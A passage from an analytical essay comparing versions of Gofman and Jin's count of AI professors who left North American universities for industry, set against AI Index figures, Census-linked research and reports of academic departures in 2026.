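Most of the differences are only one or two people. The total fell by ten, but more entries than that changed. Full departures fell by 12 while partial ones rose by two, so Gofman and Jin must have removed or reclassified at least 12 professors. Although the total fell, the counts for Washington and Facebook each rose by one, and the count for 2004 rose from zero in Perrault and colleagues' report to one in the manuscript. The University of Toronto's count fell from nine to seven.

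Georgia Tech's count is harder to explain. It has 14 departures in the 2021 update and nine in the manuscript, and it had at most 11 in the draft, because Washington and Berkeley were in the top three with 11 each. The extra year of data could account for the whole gap between 14 and nine if five of the 33 professors who left in 2019 came from Georgia Tech. But the AI Index's summary dates the university totals to 2004–2019, while its chart title gives 2004–2018. If the chart title is right, the update must have included Georgia Tech professors whom Gofman and Jin later left out.

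The number of startup founders changed even more. In the June 2021 essay, Gofman already gave the total as 211 but wrote that "close to 90" professors had founded startups, compared with 62 in the manuscript. Gofman and Jin may have reclassified people who had both a startup and a company job, or Gofman may have included founders in the essay who weren't among the 211. Simply deleting founders would have lowered the total. The 15 founders missing from the manuscript's funding comparison don't explain the gap either, because the 62 includes them.

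The essay also describes a sample of 177 student startups from 69 universities, while the manuscript's sample has 432 from 84. The essay seems to combine the revised total with results from an earlier draft, which is a good reason not to quote its other figures alongside the manuscript's.

I found only one documented difference in method. According to the 2021 AI Index, Gofman and Jin supplemented their LinkedIn search with author affiliations from Scopus, a database of academic publications. This could identify professors who listed a company on a paper but not on LinkedIn. Perrault and colleagues don't mention Scopus among the draft's sources, and Gofman and Jin don't mention it in the manuscript. If Gofman and Jin used Scopus for the update and then dropped it, that would fit the change in the count of 2018 departures, which rose from 41 to 42 and then fell to 40, but this is a guess.

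Gofman and Jin don't explain in the manuscript why the total fell from 221. They may have corrected errors during peer review or removed duplicates, and some professors may have edited their LinkedIn profiles between searches.

### The figure for 2019

The 2021 update lists 33 departures in 2019, 28 of them by tenured professors. Adding these to the manuscript's 211 would give 244, which is not the total in any version of the dataset. The update has 42 departures in 2018, two more than the manuscript, and the two versions may also differ in earlier years and in which professors they include.

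Comparing 2019 with 2018 is safer using only the update, in which departures fell by 21%. The same fall from the manuscript's 40 departures in 2018 would give about 31 in 2019, assuming the revisions would have affected both years equally.

The fall is weak evidence that the brain drain was slowing. If professors left independently of one another and at a steady rate, the difference between two yearly counts of this size would have a standard deviation of almost nine, so a drop of nine could easily be chance. The 2019 figure may also have been incomplete, because the AI Index dates the data to 2020 and some professors who had recently left might not have updated their LinkedIn profiles yet.

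The AI Index says the fall came after "a two-year increase". The manuscript's revised count is 40 departures in both 2017 and 2018, so it no longer shows an increase in the second year.

Its main text also mistakenly gives Carnegie Mellon 16 departures "in 2019", which would be almost half of that year's total. The report's summary correctly gives 16 as the university's total since 2004. The 2019 edition has a smaller error in its summary, which describes the departures as American although the data include Canadian universities.

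### The AI Brain Drain Index

Gofman and Jin also published their data as the AI Brain Drain Index. Perrault and colleagues charted the departures in a Stanford report in December 2019, three months after the draft came out, and told readers they could download the latest version from the index's own website. Gofman later wrote that Stanford had incorporated the index into its 2021 report. Although the data is called an index, both Stanford reports give the number of departures rather than the departure rates from the startup study.

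The 2019 figure appears to be the last public update, both in Stanford's reports and in the AI Brain Drain Index. Both reports offer the data behind their charts in public online folders, which should be enough to work out the yearly totals. It is less clear whether anyone can download the list of professors, because Perrault and colleagues don't say whether the file on the project's website contained individual records or only totals. Without individual records, an outsider can't tell who entered or left the count between versions, or check whether Gofman and Jin classified a particular professor correctly.

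### Departures, returns and new hires

Google's reply that many of its professors later returned to their universities is hard to check because Metz's article gives no number for the returns and doesn't separate AI professors from those in other fields. Google's spokesman, Jason Freidenfelds, also said the company hosted more than 30 visiting faculty members a year.

The dataset can't show how many professors later returned to universities. Gofman and Jin recorded when a professor's company affiliation began but don't describe subtracting those who returned. A professor who joined Google in 2013 and went back to teaching in 2015 would presumably still count as a departure. Google's visiting faculty probably make up little of the count, though. In the draft, Google hired 23 professors over fifteen years, and it hosted more visitors than that in a single year.

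The 211 are gross departures. The net change in a university's AI faculty also depends on who arrives:

net change = new hires + returns − departures to industry − other exits

Professors also leave by retiring or moving to other universities. If a university with 20 AI professors loses two to companies, regains one who had left earlier for a company, and hires two more, it has had two gross departures but now has 21 professors. Partial departures don't reduce the headcount, so at most 141 of the 211 departures reduced it.

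Adding up hires across universities can give a misleading picture of the whole field, because many hires only move a professor from one university to another. Perrault and colleagues report that 29% of new faculty hires in North American computing departments came from another academic institution in 2018. If a professor leaves for Google, their university may hire a replacement from a second university, which then hires someone with a new PhD. The universities report two hires, although the field has replaced only one person.

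Computer science faculties grew over much of the period, so universities as a group hired more people than they lost. But according to the 2021 AI Index, the number of new AI PhDs taking academic jobs in North America stayed roughly level between 2010 and 2019, while the total number of graduates grew. Most of the additional graduates went into industry, whose share of new AI PhDs rose from 44% to 66%.

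Counting gross departures suits Gofman and Jin's question about students. If a department's only deep learning professor spends three years at Google, the students who graduate in that time gain little from the professor's later return. But showing that universities are running out of people to teach AI would require the net change, which the dataset doesn't contain.

In data from Akcigit and colleagues, about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry five years later. If the same share applied to the 141 full departures, about 42 of those professors would have left industry by then. Google's "many" would then be fair, though most of the professors would have stayed in industry. This calculation is only illustrative, because the sample includes many researchers who were never professors.

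### Other ways of counting

Researchers have also measured moves to industry using publication records and government employment data. These sources cover far more people than a hand search can, but the studies that use them define "AI researcher" and "move" differently.

| Dataset | Who it covers | Source | What counts as a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gofman–Jin | Tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities | LinkedIn profiles | Starting a company job or startup, even part-time |
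| Jurowetzki and colleagues | Authors of AI papers | Publication records | A change from a university to a company affiliation on papers |
| Census-linked study | US researchers who publish mostly in AI | Publication and employment records | A change of main job from a university to an employer outside higher education |

Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues used publication records for *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*. They found a growing net flow of researchers from academia to industry, which a count of departures alone can't establish. Jurowetzki's later study, *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025), used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications. According to Akcigit and colleagues, it found that researchers who moved to industry went on to produce less novel work.

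Many researchers who leave for industry stop publishing, so tracking people through their papers can fail soon after they leave. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years after the move, the chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points more for those who went to industry, a drop of about a third from its earlier level. LinkedIn profiles and employment records can be used to track people whether or not they still publish.

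Akcigit and colleagues use papers only to identify AI researchers, then follow their jobs in the Census records for 2001–2021. Someone counts as an academic if their highest-paying job is at a college or university, and counts as having left academia when that job is somewhere else. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education, so a move from a university to a hospital would count. This matters because researchers over 45 tended to move to health care and social assistance.

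The two datasets can classify the same person differently. Yann LeCun, who held posts at both New York University and Facebook, is a partial departure under Gofman and Jin's rules. If Facebook paid him more than the university did, he would appear in the Census data as having left academia. A professor who founded a startup and took no salary from it might not appear in the Census data as having moved. The Census study also leaves out Canadian universities such as Toronto.

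Both sources are incomplete. Akcigit and colleagues have a large sample, but they could link only 63% of the author entries on papers to Census records, partly because many names are abbreviated and hard to match.

### Who moves, and what they gain

In the Census study by Akcigit and colleagues, the yearly share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Gofman and Jin's average rates were much lower, at 0.6% and 1.2%. However, the Census study includes many young researchers who had not become professors, and the share leaving was much higher among researchers under 40, rising from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Gofman and Jin missed most of the leavers.

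Pay is another sign of how different the two populations are. Academic AI researchers in the Census data earned an average of only $87,000 in 2021, and their real earnings had fallen by 22% since 2001. Akcigit and colleagues think that this partly reflects a growing share of PhD students and adjuncts. The fall therefore doesn't show that AI professors' pay was cut.

Moving to industry raised researchers' earnings by 63% relative to moving between universities. Among scientists in all fields, the increase was 23%. This supports Gofman and Jin's view that money drew people out of universities, but it doesn't confirm that for the 211 professors they counted, because their data doesn't include pay.

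The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job, the closest match to Gofman and Jin's partial departures, rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The share of their income from second jobs in industry also rose, from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both shares are probably too low because the employment records leave out consulting and contract work, though Gofman and Jin could include a part-time consultant who listed the work on LinkedIn.

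In each study, more AI researchers were leaving universities by the late 2010s, but professors were a small part of the growth in industry's AI workforce. Akcigit and colleagues found about 7,500 AI researchers in US industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. Even if all 211 professors were among them, they would account for only about 2% of that increase, so their importance would have to come from their knowledge and the students they would have taught.

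### Departures since 2019

I found no comparable yearly count of professors after 2019, and the Census data end in 2021. Journalists have compiled lists since then. The Atlantic roughly counted at least 80 current or former professors at just four AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese technology article. That is the number working there at one time, and the article describes these companies as hiring from many fields, including physics and philosophy, so I can't tell from it whether more AI professors left in 2026 than the 40 who left in 2018.

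The technology news site The Information listed several computer science professors who had moved to industry in 2026, according to 张's Chinese-language article *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on academic leave in March. Gofman and Jin would probably count such a move as a partial departure, which would be wrong if Jain never returned. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay in industry. This is one professor's prediction, but it suggests that Google's 2019 account of professors returning may not fit the current wave.

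AI companies now hire professors from fields that Gofman and Jin's search wasn't designed to cover. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics.

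Repeating the LinkedIn search today could find the economists if their profiles mentioned artificial intelligence, but miss Tsimerman if his didn't. Anyone extending the count would need to decide whether an AI professor is someone who develops AI, someone who studies its effects, or any professor an AI company hires.
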